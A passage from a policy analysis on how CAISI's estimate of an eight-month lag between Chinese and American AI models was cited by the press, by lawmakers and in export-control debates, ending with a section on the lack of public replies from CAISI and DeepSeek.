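Just Security argues that regular joint assessments would make restrictions on Chinese models harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism. That is probably true among US allies, but the argument is about persuasion. The proposed assessments are meant to support restrictions, and a Chinese developer would not regard two allied governments as neutral. An evaluator from a country without close ties to either side would answer the charge of bias better.

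### How politicians and the press used the eight-month figure

The eight-month figure was mainly used as reassurance. On 17 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers and AI leaders "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, and gave CAISI's figure as an example. The article did not mention the non-public tests or that other methods gave shorter lags. It also left out CAISI's cost verdict, although much of it was about the low prices of Chinese models.

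By then, some commentators considered the estimate out of date. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, as writing that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag and reduced the gap to weeks. The joint hacking results a week later showed that his claim was too sweeping. Khanna's letter in August used a range of three to six months, even though it also cited the joint assessment.

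Senator Ted Budd cited the V4 Pro evaluation in *CAISI Letter* (June 2026) as an example of CAISI publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, and asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing. The letter didn't repeat the eight-month figure, so the caveats about that figure don't apply to it.

People debating export controls refer to the American lead in general more often than to CAISI's estimate. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, wrote in December 2026 that several people in Washington wanted stricter controls to extend the lead. When Qian asked how long a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Supporters of the controls can say that a long lead shows they are working or that a short one shows they need tightening, so changing the estimate by a few months is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

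The exact number matters more in arguments about slowing AI development. Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. On that argument, a lead of eight months allows twice as long a slowdown as a lead of four, and Epoch AI's and CAISI's estimates differ by about that much.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States. In the foreword, the chairmen write that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. They do not give CAISI's figure of eight months there. They do cite NIST, but for its finding that a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The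 chairmen were arguing that Chinese models had become dangerous, and an eight-month lag would not have helped their case.

### Replies from CAISI and DeepSeek

Neither CAISI nor DeepSeek appears to have replied publicly to the criticism.

CAISI came closest to replying in its July report on GLM-5.2, where it explained more of its method. It also warned that tests run through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online services might give different results from its own, especially on security. But it did not mention the critics, define the cost filter's thresholds or say why the May results had left out other Chinese models. The order to pause public reports may have made a fuller answer difficult, though CAISI had more than a month to give one before the order became public.
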